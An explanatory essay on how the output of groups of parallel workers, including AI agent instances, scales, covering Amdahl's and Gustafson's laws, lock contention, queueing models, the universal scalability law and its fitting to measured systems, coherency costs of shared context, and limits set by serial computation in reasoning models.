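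A job that grows with the number of workers can also become fixed. If only 300 hours of relevant reading exist, for example, the 20-hour survey stops growing at 30 instances. Gustafson's claim that users generally expand their problems is therefore plausible for simulations, which can always use a finer grid, but less so for work that ends when somebody has the answer.

### What the extra work is worth

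Scaled speedup counts all work equally. The speedup of 45.5 for the larger survey means that 90 instances do 45.5 times as much work in 20 hours as one instance could, but it doesn't measure how much better the survey is.

The first part of the work is usually the most valuable. A sensible lead instance, for example, assigns the most relevant documents first. Suppose ten times as much reading yields only twice as many useful findings. Going from 9 instances to 90 then multiplies the work by 9.1 and the bill by ten, but only doubles the number of useful findings the client gets.

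The wave simulation gives a less arbitrary example. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance between grid points. Making the grid 32 times as fine cuts the error by a factor of about 32, but takes 1,024 times as many points and 32 times as many steps, or nearly 33,000 times the work. Denning makes the same point about algorithms whose work grows with the square of the problem's size, since they need four times as many processors for a problem twice as large. The work grows this way in a survey that compares every document with every other, so ten times as many instances could compare only about three times as many documents in the same time.

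But the last part of the work can sometimes be worth more than the first. If a company wants to know that its software contains no flaw of a certain kind, it has to examine all of the code, because a flaw could be in the last 10%. With ten times as many workers, the company may be able to finish such a job by a deadline that a smaller group would miss.

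## Contention, or waiting for a shared resource

Some work is serial because one step needs the results of another. In the literature survey, nobody can merge the notes before the readers have written them, and no equipment would change that. Contention can make work serial even when the steps are independent. If all the readers needed an archive with a single desk, they could go in any order but would have to take turns, and a second desk would shorten the queue.

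### A lock on a shared file

Suppose two AI agents are improving the same program file. One speeds up a function while the other fixes a bug in a different function. Both started from the same version, and each saves the whole file when it finishes, so the later save erases the earlier agent's work without warning either agent. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, which database engineers call a lost update. In a test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry with no protection, and silent overwriting occurred in all 20 trials.

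The usual protection is a *lock*, a marker that gives one worker the sole right to change something until that worker releases the lock. The second agent then has to wait until the first has saved its version, and starts from that version. Both changes survive, but only one agent can work on the file at a time. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, adds that a lock protects data only if every piece of code takes the lock before touching the data, and that developers must ensure this themselves.

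Locks can slow AI agents far more than they slow databases. A database transaction usually ends within milliseconds. An agent that locks a file before reading it and releases it after saving holds the lock while it reasons, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, can take minutes.

### The machine-repairman model

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a model that fits this situation. A factory has N machines and one repairman. Each machine runs for an average time Z before it breaks down, and the repairman takes an average time S to fix it. If he is busy, broken machines queue. *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-Cores* (Gunther, Subramanyam and Parvu, 2011) applies the same model to processors that exchange data over one connection. For AI agents, Z is the average time an agent works independently, and S is the average time it holds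 the lock. The file replaces the repairman as the *server*, the resource that only one worker can use at a time.

Let R(N) be the average time a worker spends at the server, including any wait. Each worker completes a round of independent work and service every Z + R(N), so the group's throughput is

X(N) = N / (Z + R(N))

A single worker never waits. Its R is just S, and its throughput is 1/(S + Z).

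The server can finish at most one request every S, so the group's throughput can never exceed 1/S. Once the workers keep the server permanently busy, each additional worker makes everyone's round longer by S, and the group completes no more rounds per hour than before. Dividing the maximum throughput by that of a single worker gives a ceiling on relative capacity of (S + Z)/S. If σ is the share of a single worker's round that it spends at the server,

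σ = S / (S + Z)

then the ceiling is 1/σ.

### Amdahl's law as the worst case

How quickly a group approaches this ceiling depends on when the requests arrive. Gunther (2002), in *A New Interpretation of Amdahl's Law and Geometric Scaling*, worked out the worst case, in which all N workers reach the server together and each round lasts until the server has dealt with all of them. A round then takes NS + Z, and relative capacity is

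C(N) = N(S + Z) / (NS + Z)

Dividing the top and bottom by S + Z gives

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

This is Amdahl's law with σ in place of the serial fraction. No part of the work here is logically indivisible, but taking turns at the server has the same effect on throughput, so even a full speedup curve can't show whether the cause is indivisible work or contention.

This result holds only if the workers stay in step. Gunther points out that they would normally drift apart after one round, because the server releases them one by one and they return at different times. To keep them in step, a rule must either hold the early ones back until the last has finished or stop everyone whenever one worker is at the server. Some AI systems have such a rule. Yang and colleagues describe agents that work in rounds, with a barrier that keeps any agent from starting the next round until all have completed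 the current one. If every agent updates a shared plan at the end of its round, the requests arrive close together each time.

The formula is the worst case only if the server's speed doesn't depend on queue length. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on queueing, names this as the single assumption behind such limits. If each request takes longer when more workers are waiting, throughput can fall as workers are added, and the universal scalability law adds a term for this.

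### Two minutes in every twenty

Suppose each agent needs the shared file for 2 minutes in every 20. Then S is 2, Z is 18 and σ is 0.1. One agent completes 3 rounds an hour and the file allows at most 30, so the maximum speedup is 10.

For agents that arrive at random times, the average wait follows from a rule in lecture slides by Jain (2008). An arriving worker finds, on average, the queue that the other N − 1 workers would form without it:

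R(N) = S × (1 + Q(N − 1))

Q is the average number of workers at the server, waiting or being served. A single agent spends 2 of its 20 minutes at the file, so Q(1) is 0.1. With two agents, each therefore spends 2 × (1 + 0.1) = 2.2 minutes there. Repeating the calculation, adding one agent at a time, gives the figures below for random arrivals.

| Agents | Random arrivals: relative capacity | Random arrivals: minutes per round | All together: relative capacity | All together: minutes per round |
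|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 21 | 3.57 | 28 |
| 10 | 8.32 | 24 | 5.26 | 38 |
| 20 | 9.99 | 40 | 6.90 | 58 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 200 | 9.17 | 218 |

Timing matters most near ten agents, where random arrivals give 58% more output than simultaneous ones. If working times were fixed and starts were two minutes apart, ten agents would never wait for the file and would reach the full 10, the most any timetable allows. With 100 agents, random arrivals give only 9% more output than simultaneous ones, and each agent spends most of its 200-minute round waiting.

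In *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), Holtman and Gunther simulated the same case, with 10% of each worker's time spent at the server. With 100 workers arriving at random, relative capacity was about 10, and about 90 workers were waiting at any moment. When each visit to the server suspended all other workers, relative capacity was 9.2, close to the formula's 9.17.

### Remedies and their costs

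The simplest remedy is to hold the resource for less time. If an agent does its reasoning before it takes the lock, it might need the file for only 30 seconds. Moving the other 90 seconds into independent work lowers σ to 0.025 and raises the ceiling from 10 to 40. However, the file may change while the agent is reasoning, so the agent has to check the current version after taking the lock and may have to redo its reasoning. Agents running on faster models also hold locks for less time. But a model that does everything twice as fast halves Z along with S, so the group's output doubles while σ and the number of agents worth having stay the same.

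Splitting the resource lets more workers use it at once. With a lock on each function instead of one on the whole file, two agents can change different functions at the same time. If each half of the file has its own lock and both halves are equally busy, the ceiling doubles to 20. If 80% of requests go to one half, the ceiling rises only to 12.5, because that half becomes the bottleneck.

More locks also mean more overhead. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* estimates that taking a lock takes about a hundred times as long as a simple instruction, so a program that locked every instruction separately would need a hundred processors to match one processor running without locks. For agents, this delay is tiny compared with minutes of reasoning, but deadlock is a more serious problem. If one agent holds function A and needs B while another holds B and needs A, both wait forever. Agents can avoid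 this by always taking locks in an agreed order. They can also release what they hold and try again, although two agents that do this at the same times may never make progress. Waiting longer before each retry often solves this.

Private copies let agents work without waiting for each other, but conflicts between their changes then have to be resolved when the copies are merged. Yang and colleagues cite results for CAID, a coding system whose agents scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% in a shared workspace, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. Automatic merging finds changes to the same lines, but it can miss other conflicts, such as when one agent renames a function that another agent's code calls. Merges can also form a queue if one worker has to do them all. Private copies aren't always possible, though. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that agents can't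 each have their own version of a live production database.

In *optimistic concurrency*, a method described in Kung and Robinson's *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981), a worker reads shared data without locking it and makes its changes on local copies. Before publishing them, it checks whether another worker has changed the data it read. If not, its changes take effect. Otherwise it discards them and starts again. Kung and Robinson argued that locks are often unnecessary. For example, if two processes each pick one of 1,000 objects at random, a lock is needed only about once in every 1,000 transactions.

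In the simplest version, workers still check and publish one at a time, so σ becomes small but not zero. Repeated work is the larger problem. Suppose each change that another agent publishes has a 1% chance of invalidating what an agent is doing. If nine other agents each publish one change while it works, its work has a 91% chance of surviving. If 99 others do so, the chance is 37%. An unlucky worker might fail repeatedly, so Kung and Robinson let it lock the whole database for one attempt.

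### Locks and retries with AI agents

Lyu and colleagues tested both approaches on ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks, with two agents per pair and ten runs of each. In one pair, the first agent had to repair several services running a faulty version of their software. The second had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, using the version it was running at the time. Without coordination, the second agent read the version number before the repair, and the first listed the services to repair before the trial copy existed. Both reported success, but the trial copy was running the faulty version. The agents never changed the same object, so giving each its own set of objects to change would not have prevented the error.

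Running the two agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds. With locks, they deadlocked, because each had locked everything it read at the start and then needed to change something the other had locked. The system cancelled the second agent's work and restarted it, and the run took 53.1 seconds. With optimistic concurrency, the second agent discarded about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

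Across all ten pairs, uncoordinated agents were about 1.5 times as fast as agents working in sequence, but only 13% of their runs ended correctly. With locks, agents were 1.04 times as fast as in sequence, and there were 0.81 deadlocks per run. With optimistic concurrency, they were 0.93 times as fast and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

Lyu and colleagues' system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides what to repair. In the example above, the second agent corrected the version number and kept the rest of its work, and the run took 32.8 seconds. Over the ten pairs, this method was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence and used 1.15 times the tokens, but in 5% of runs an agent wrongly judged that a change didn't affect it. The system also has to be able to undo changes made in the wrong order, so an agent must wait before taking a step that can't be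 undone, such as making a payment or sending an email.

The researchers chose the pairs to make the agents conflict, so the experiment doesn't measure how often conflicts happen in ordinary work. It does show that locks and retries can use up nearly all the gain from a second agent when both agents read widely and share what they change.

### What AI instances queue for

Adding more units of a resource raises the ceiling in proportion, provided that any unit can serve any worker. For example, ten identical servers have ten times the ceiling of one. How much this helps depends on the resource.

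A company that needs more accelerators, the chips that run AI models, can usually buy or rent them. The whole industry can't expand as quickly, because it depends on the supply of chips and of the memory from which Li and Bye derived their estimates. Machines that build and test software are easier to add, since they are ordinary computers. With enough of them, no agent has to wait for a free machine, but adding machines doesn't make a half-hour test run any faster.

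Laboratory equipment can also be bought, but it may take months to arrive, and it needs space and people to maintain it. A telescope or a particle collider may be the only one of its kind. A second incubator lets a laboratory grow two cultures at once, but neither grows faster, so growing time remains on the critical path.

A human reviewer's time is harder to buy. A company can hire more reviewers, but it may have to find people with rare expertise and train them. Sometimes only one person can do the review, such as the client whose wishes the work has to meet or the official who must sign for it. Suppose this person needs 2 minutes to review a piece of work that takes an instance 18 minutes. Ten instances are enough to keep the reviewer fully occupied. If a new model does the same work in 1.8 minutes, two instances are enough, and the reviewer still approves at most 30 pieces an hour. Reviewing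 only a sample would raise that limit but could let mistakes through.

An instance that approves all work is easy to copy, but a company may have chosen a single approver to keep decisions consistent. Two approvers could each accept a change that makes sense alone but conflicts with one the other has accepted. To prevent this, they would have to spend time telling each other what they had approved, which a single approver would not need to do.

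## Coherency costs and the universal scalability law

The time that two approvers spend telling each other what they have accepted is a coherency cost. Processors have a similar cost because they have to keep their caches consistent. Suppose two processors each hold a copy of a counter that stands at 5. If one raises its copy to 6, the other copy is *stale*, and a program that reads it gets the wrong number. Computers prevent this with a coherency protocol. In one common kind, a processor sends a notice over a shared connection before it changes an item. The other processors monitor the connection and discard any copies they hold. When one of them next needs the counter, it has to fetch the new value, which takes much longer than reading its own cache.

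Reading alone causes no such traffic. A hundred processors can search the same text, each with its own copy, and no copy becomes stale. But if several processors keep writing to the same item, each write makes the other copies stale, and the item travels back and forth between caches. Gunther therefore lists text search and read-only queries among the jobs that scale ideally. He counts online reservation systems and database updates among the worst cases, because they have both coherency costs and queues.

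### From pairs of workers to a formula

N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten workers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Suppose every pair has to exchange updates during a job. Different pairs can do this at the same time, but each worker still has N − 1 colleagues to deal with. Let κ be the time one colleague costs, as a share of the time a single worker needs for the whole job. Adding this to the time under Amdahl's law gives

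T(N) = σ × T(1) + (1 − σ) × T(1)/N + κ(N − 1) × T(1)

Dividing T(1) by T(N), and then multiplying the top and bottom by N, gives the universal scalability law:

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The numerator, N, is the capacity the group would have with no losses. The σ term covers indivisible work and contention and grows in proportion to the number of added workers. The κ term covers coherency costs and grows roughly with the square of N. If κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and if σ is also zero, capacity is N.

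Gunther first called this the "super serial" model because he saw it as an extension of Amdahl's serial fraction, according to *How to Quantify Scalability*, a summary from his consulting company, Performance Dynamics. He later derived it from the machine-repairman model by letting each repair take longer when more machines are waiting. Some papers, including the one by Holtman and Gunther, write α for σ and β for κ.

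### When another worker makes the group slower

In the 100-hour survey, σ is 0.1. Suppose each reader also has to spend 6 minutes with every other reader, comparing definitions and sorting out overlaps. Six minutes is a thousandth of 100 hours, so κ is 0.001. In hours, the survey takes

T(N) = 10 + 90/N + 0.1(N − 1)

| Instances | Reading, hours each | Updates, hours each | Survey, hours | Relative capacity | Amdahl's law |
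|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 3 | 2.9 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 90 | 1 | 8.9 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 29.9 | 40.2 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 89.9 | 100 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Ninety instances take as long as ten and cost nine times as much. Nine hundred take as long as one.

The location of the peak follows from what one more worker saves and costs. As a share of T(1), an added worker shortens the divisible part by about (1 − σ)/N² and lengthens the exchange of updates by κ. The group stops getting faster when these are equal, which happens at

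N* = √((1 − σ)/κ)

For the survey this is √(0.9/0.001), or 30. Any larger group is in the range of retrograde scaling.

Cutting the planning and merging from 10 hours to 5 would raise the peak capacity from 6.3 to 9.0, still with about 31 instances. Halving κ instead would move the peak to 42 instances and raise the peak capacity only to 7.0.

The curve is also quite flat near its peak. Twenty instances finish the survey in 16.4 hours, half an hour later than thirty, but use 328 instance-hours instead of 477. Running the peak number of instances makes sense only for a client who wants the survey as early as possible, regardless of how many instance-hours it uses. If 60 instances have two surveys to do, two groups of 30 finish both in 15.9 hours, whereas one group of 60 would need 17.4 hours for each.

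*Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to divide a fixed number of robots among several tasks. Its algorithm allocates robots according to how much each additional one would improve performance on a task. In one example, it split 24 robots among four tasks into teams of 11, 9, 3 and 1, with more robots on the easier tasks. With a large swarm, the easy tasks gain little from further robots, so the best division favours the difficult ones.

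### Fitting the law to measurements

Rearranging the law gives a simple way to read σ and κ from measured capacities:

(N/C(N) − 1) / (N − 1) = σ + κN

The left side equals the Karp–Flatt metric, e. If the law holds, plotting e against N gives a straight line with intercept σ and slope κ. In the survey with an hour of briefing per added instance, e was 0.12, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.26 for 2, 4, 8 and 16 instances. These values lie on a line with σ = 0.10 and κ = 0.01. Speedup therefore peaks at about 9.5 instances, which is why 16 were slower than 8.

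One measurement gives a single point, which isn't enough to determine the line. For example, Amdahl's estimate for two processors gave an e of 0.11. If the whole loss is contention, σ is 0.11, and 16 processors would have a capacity of 6.0. If the whole loss is coherency cost, κ is 0.056, capacity peaks at 2.4 with four processors, and 16 processors would have barely more capacity than one.

Real measurements also contain errors, which matter most in small groups. If Amdahl's two processors actually did 1.75 times the work of one instead of 1.8 times, e would be 0.14. Gunther and colleagues recommend measuring throughput for at least six group sizes, each time after the system has settled. A statistics program then finds the σ and κ that bring the curve closest to all the points. A later version of the law has a third parameter, which Hamann and Reina interpret as the throughput of one worker.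 Estimating it along with σ and κ helps because every C(N) is a ratio to that throughput, so an error in measuring it would distort them all.

Gunther and colleagues applied the method to memcached, a program that keeps frequently requested data in memory for large websites. The workers were *threads*, parts of a program that can run simultaneously. For version 1.2.8, run with up to 12 threads, the fit gave a σ of 0.0255 and a κ of 0.0210, which puts the peak at 6.8 threads. The measured throughput did peak between 6 and 7 threads. With this σ alone, seven threads would have a capacity of 6.1, but the κ term reduces it to 3.4. Two later versions had a σ three to four times as large but almost the same κ, and they peaked at nearly the same number of threads.

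The parameters don't identify the code responsible, so the analysts discussed them with engineers who knew the program. All the threads shared one lock on the stored data, and every request also updated a shared table of statistics. The engineers divided the data into sections with separate locks and gave each thread its own statistics. In a comparison, the old program peaked at 22 threads and the new one at 48. The old program had peaked at 6 or 7 threads in the earlier measurements, so this comparison probably used a different set-up.

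Here are two more fits alongside the one for memcached. Gunther and colleagues fitted the law to programs that analyse networks on a graphics processor, and Holtman and Gunther fitted it to WebSphere, a program that runs business applications. The capacities are calculated from the fitted parameters.

| System | Workers counted | σ | κ | Peak | Capacity at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| memcached 1.2.8 | threads | 0.0255 | 0.0210 | 7 | 3.4 |
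| Network analysis | threads | 0.1008 | 0.00405 | 15 | 4.6 |
| WebSphere | simulated users | 0.1817 | 0.00047 | 42 | 4.5 |

WebSphere has by far the largest σ but reaches its peak last, because its κ is so small. ZooKeeper, a program whose servers vote to agree on shared data, has a fitted κ of 0.16, which puts its peak at about two servers. A majority vote needs at least three, so ZooKeeper is past its peak from the start. Operators add servers anyway, because a larger group can keep working when one fails.

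### How far a fit can be extrapolated

A fit can describe the measured range well and still give a poor forecast for larger groups. Gunther and colleagues tested business software written in Java with up to 800 simulated users, and throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of users. A fit to those measurements predicted that throughput would peak at about 12,200 users. When they included measurements at higher loads, the predicted peak fell to about 2,040.

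They argue that the first forecast was not a failure of the law, because the early measurements contained no information about a limit in the Java software that appeared only under heavier load. This seems fair as a defence of the formula, but the forecast would still have misled someone who bought equipment for 12,000 users. When the data are nearly linear, κ is close to zero, and a tiny change in κ moves the predicted peak by thousands of users. A fit to data from ten AI instances would be similarly weak evidence about how a thousand would perform, especially if new sources of delay, such as a provider's rate limit, appear only between those two sizes.

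More measurements can also raise the estimated peak. In tests of Hadoop, which splits the processing of large data sets across many machines, an early fit put the peak at 48 machines, and a later fit that included more data points put it at 95.

### Speedups above N and negative σ

The Hadoop tests are better known for *superlinear* scaling, meaning that the measured speedup was greater than the number of machines. The job sorted 100 gigabytes of random data on rented machines with one disk each. The law can't produce superlinear scaling with positive parameters. Gunther's group fitted it anyway and got a σ of −0.0288 and a κ of 0.000447.

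A negative σ can't be a share of time. In the formula, it acts as a gain from each added worker, which the κ term eventually cancels. In the first fit, the two cancel at about 65 machines, and the predicted speedup is less than N beyond that.

The superlinear speedup came from a fault in the baseline. A machine working alone sent data to its disk faster than the disk could store it, so some writes failed and Hadoop had to restart the tasks that had made them. In 12 runs on one machine, up to four tasks failed per run, and runs with more restarts took longer. In a larger cluster, each machine had less to write, so the disk was less of a bottleneck. In repeat tests on machines with four disks each, the single machine had no such failures, and the speedup was no longer superlinear. The scaling looked worse because the extra disks had made the single machine faster. An AI instance with an overfull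 context window is a misleading baseline in the same way.

A superlinear speedup can also be a measurement error. Gunther and colleagues found efficiencies of up to 1.13 in tests of a web application and traced them to the tool that generated the simulated users.

But some groups do achieve more than N times the output of one worker. Hamann and Reina think this is possible only when each added worker brings several resources, such as memory as well as computation. For example, three robots that attach to each other can cross a gap too wide for one. A single robot's output is zero, so the speedup is infinite. Sharing discoveries can also help. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes parallel methods in which workers use partial information that one of them has found.

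### Is the law universal?

Gunther calls the law universal because it doesn't refer to any particular kind of machine; the details of a system only affect the values of σ and κ. He argues that a curve with a peak needs the quadratic term, and that these two parameters are enough for all practical purposes. A more detailed law may exist, but he thinks it would have to include this one as a limiting case, as Einstein's theory of gravitation includes Newton's. Gunther and colleagues see little value in modelling exactly how performance declines after the peak, since engineers would rather remove the cause.

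Hamann and Reina object that the law describes the curve without explaining it. The quadratic term assumes that every worker interacts with all the others, or with a constant fraction of them. The queueing derivation doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that delays grow nonlinearly.

Their own model starts with individual workers, each of which is working alone, interacting with others, or blocked. Workers change state at certain rates when they meet. In the simplest version, only those working alone produce anything. As the group grows, encounters become more frequent, and more workers end up interacting or blocked. One choice of rates gives approximately the universal scalability law, but κ has to equal σ². In the survey, that would make κ 0.01 and put the peak at about 10 instances instead of 30. Other rates give other curves. The model also makes a simplifying assumption that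 any two workers are equally likely to meet.

Hamann had earlier described robot swarms with another curve that has a peak, aN^b × e^(cN), where c is negative. Beyond the peak, this curve eventually falls exponentially, whereas capacity under the universal scalability law falls roughly as 1/N. Measurements from small groups may fit both curves equally well, even though the curves give very different forecasts for large groups. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) points out that the universal scalability law can never explain why some quantities in cities grow with fractional powers of the city's size.

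A good fit also doesn't prove that coherency costs are the cause. In simulations by Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues, robots moved over a floor of black and white tiles and voted on which colour was more common. When the robots could pass through each other, the vote's accuracy levelled off as the group grew. When they got in each other's way, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. The universal scalability law described this second pattern well, even though the fall came from physical crowding rather than stale information.

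Gunther advises readers of Web Performance Calendar that falling throughput is a sign of point-to-point exchanges, and that they should look for these in the code rather than for queues. This advice needs some care, because one of the memcached repairs was to a lock, and a lock can cause both contention and coherency losses. Workers queue for it, and it is also shared data that passes between the processors' caches.

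### Costs per colleague and costs per finding

Communication among all the workers doesn't always produce a quadratic term. Suppose the readers' notes for the whole survey take 10 hours to read, and every instance has to read everyone else's. With two instances, each reads half of the notes, which takes 5 hours. With 90, each reads almost all of them, which takes 9.9 hours. The time for the survey is

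T(N) = 10 + 90/N + 10(N − 1)/N = 20 + 80/N

This is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 0.2. The ceiling on speedup falls from 10 to 5, but there is no peak, because each colleague writes fewer notes as the group grows, so the total doesn't rise.

Retrograde scaling appears when each worker takes up a fixed amount of its colleagues' time, however little work it has done. A regular status report takes up time in this way, as does a meeting to compare two outlines. The 6 minutes in the survey are also fixed, so an instance that reads for 18 minutes takes up as much of its colleagues' time as one that reads for 9 hours.

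The delay from conversations can also grow faster than the law assumes. If all the instances shared one channel that only one pair could use at a time, conversations would queue. Ten instances would need 4.5 hours for their 45 conversations, and 30 would need 43.5 hours. Capacity would then peak at 4.3, with 10 instances.

If a single lead briefs everyone in turn while the others wait, the curve is the same as for direct exchanges between all pairs. With 6 minutes per briefing, the lead takes 0.1(N − 1) hours, as in the survey. The quadratic term therefore means only that each added worker adds a fixed amount to the elapsed time, and pairwise communication is one possible reason.

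### Trees and neighbours

How fast coherency costs grow depends on which instances have to communicate with each other. In a tree, the instances combine their updates in pairs, then one instance from each pair combines the result with that of another pair, and so on until a single update covers the whole group. That update then travels back down by the same route. Each doubling of the group adds only two steps, one up and one down.

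Some jobs need even less communication. In the wave simulation at Sandia, each processor exchanged values only with its four neighbours, however many processors there were. If each reader in the survey needed updates from only four others, the time spent on updates would stay at 24 minutes.

The table gives the relative capacity for the survey under each arrangement, with 6 minutes per exchange or step.

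| Instances | All pairs | Tree | Four neighbours | No coherency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 90 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| 900 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

Changing from all pairs to a tree hardly matters with ten instances but saves 7.5 hours with 90. The tree's capacity also falls eventually, but so slowly that a million instances would still have a capacity of 7.1.

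These gains depend on strong assumptions. A step in the tree takes 6 minutes only if the combined update stays as short as the original ones, so each instance that combines updates has to leave something out. Updates also take longer to reach everyone. With 90 instances, this may take 14 steps, or nearly an hour and a half, and an instance that works from an old definition in the meantime may have to redo that work. Restricting communication to neighbours is safe in the wave simulation because a wave reaches distant points only by passing through the points in between. In a survey, the same restriction could miss contradictions, because any two documents might contradict each other.

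Another option is a central notebook where each instance writes its findings once and looks up what it needs, so no pair has to communicate directly. This lowers κ, but instances may have to queue to change the notebook, which raises σ.

A system needs fewer updates when its data doesn't have to be consistent, and Web Performance Calendar notes that many distributed systems avoid situations in which it must be. A website can safely show a visitor count that is ten minutes old, but it needs current data to avoid selling the same seat twice. *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* (2015) applies the idea to companies by analogy and recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision.

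### What AI instances have to keep consistent

For AI instances, the shared state consists mainly of plans, code, findings and assumptions. An instance keeps up with changes by reading them, which uses tokens and takes up room in its context window.

Suppose every instance in a group posts a 500-token update each hour, and all the others read it. With 10 instances, each reads 4,500 tokens an hour, and the whole group reads 45,000. With 90 instances, each reads 44,500 tokens an hour, and the group reads about 4 million. Nine times as many instances do 89 times as much reading. In the larger group, updates would fill an instance's 200,000-token context window in about four and a half hours, leaving no room for the documents.

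Language models read text much faster than they write it, so reading each other's updates may not add many hours at first. It may instead increase the bill, or lead to mistakes by instances whose context is full of other instances' updates. Someone who measured only the group's speed could then get a κ near zero and miss most of the added expense and errors.

Plans, code and findings change in different ways. A plan changes rarely, but a revision usually affects every instance, so it can make all the other instances' copies stale. Code changes constantly, but most changes matter only to instances whose work uses the changed part. If the program is clearly divided, it may be enough for instances working on connected parts to communicate with each other. Findings mostly add to earlier ones without making them wrong, so their coherency cost depends more on the number of findings than on the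 number of instances that found them.

Assumptions are the hardest to keep consistent because instances often don't write them down. One reader in the survey might take "productivity" to mean output per hour, while another takes it to mean output per employee. These choices don't change any file, so even a system like that of Lyu and colleagues, which notifies agents when something they have read changes, would not catch the difference. It may appear only during the merge, after the reading is finished.

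In processors, a coherency protocol marks or removes every stale copy in the caches, but a context window has no such mechanism. When an instance reads a new version of a file, the old version normally stays in its context, and the instance has to work out which one is current.

Settling the assumptions in advance can lower κ, but it adds serial work. Suppose the lead instance spends an extra half hour writing definitions into the plan, and this cuts the time each pair of readers needs from 6 minutes to 3. With 30 instances, the survey then takes about 15 hours instead of 15.9. With five instances, it takes 28.7 hours instead of 28.4, because they save less time on updates than the lead spends on the definitions.

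## How much of a reasoning task must be done in order

Trees, private copies and clearer plans can reduce contention and coherency costs, but they don't shorten a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. The number of instances a reasoning task can use therefore depends on how long that chain is relative to the total work.

### Bounds from total work and the critical path

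Let W be the total work in a job, measured as the time one worker would need, and let D be the length of its critical path. N workers can do at most N hours of work in an hour, so the job takes at least W/N. It also takes at least D:

T(N) ≥ the larger of W/N and D

Ronald Graham in 1966 and Richard Brent in 1974 proved results that give an upper bound as well. Suppose no worker stays idle while a step is ready to start. The periods in which all N workers are busy can add up to at most W/N, because N workers would finish all the work in that time. Whenever a worker is idle, every step that could be under way already is, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. Those periods can add up to at most D. Together, this gives

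T(N) ≤ W/N + D

If the survey takes 10 hours of planning and merging, plus an hour to read each of 90 documents, W is 100 hours. The critical path is the planning and merging plus one document, or 11 hours.

| Instances | Lower bound, hours | Actual time, hours | Upper bound, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1 | 20 | 22.1 |
| 45 | 11 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 90 | 11 | 11 | 12.1 |

Neither W/N nor D can exceed the shortest possible time, so any schedule that follows this rule takes at most twice as long as the best one, not counting communication costs.

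The lower bound limits speedup to W/D, which is 9.1 here. Unlike Amdahl's formula, this limit doesn't require a stage in which one worker works alone. For example, ten separate enquiries, each a chain of ten one-hour steps, can keep ten instances busy throughout. W/D is then 10, so an eleventh instance would have nothing to do.

### Problems that probably have no fast parallel method

A job may have a long critical path only because nobody has found a better method. One worker who adds a million numbers keeps a running total, which makes a chain of a million steps. A large group can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, and finish in 20 rounds.

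Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems need, classifies problems by whether they allow such a shortcut. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NC contains those that a parallel machine can solve much faster, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Adding numbers is in NC.

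A problem in P is *P-complete* if a parallel machine can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore lead to fast parallel methods for every problem in P. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The standard example of a P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which involves finding the output of a network of logic gates for a given input. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, because each gate needs the outputs of earlier ones.

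In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if it has no fast parallel method of this kind. They argue that general mathematical questions, simulations of colliding objects and long sequences of decisions are inherently serial. A school maths problem, for example, resembles a circuit whose gates do arithmetic. They hypothesize that progress on many important tasks requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

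The theory covers only the hardest cases and how solving time grows with problem size. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximation. Even a P-complete problem can allow large speedups. For example, 1,000 processors can evaluate a circuit with a million gates, arranged in 1,000 layers of 1,000, in 1,000 steps. A school problem with ten operations is too small for the theory to predict how fast anyone can solve it.

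### One token after another

A language model produces one token at a time. To choose a token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each using the output of the one before. Many chips can share the calculation within a layer, but the model normally can't choose a token until it has chosen all the earlier ones. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), this sequential process dominates the running time when a reasoning model generates text.

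The fixed number of layers limits how much serial computation a model can do before each token. A model can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, because each token it writes becomes input for the next. A model with 60 layers produces its first token after 60 stages of calculation, but if it writes 1,000 tokens of working, the chain can be 60,000 stages long. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit as the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) adds that neither meaningless filler tokens nor training a model to answer without writing the chain removes the limit.

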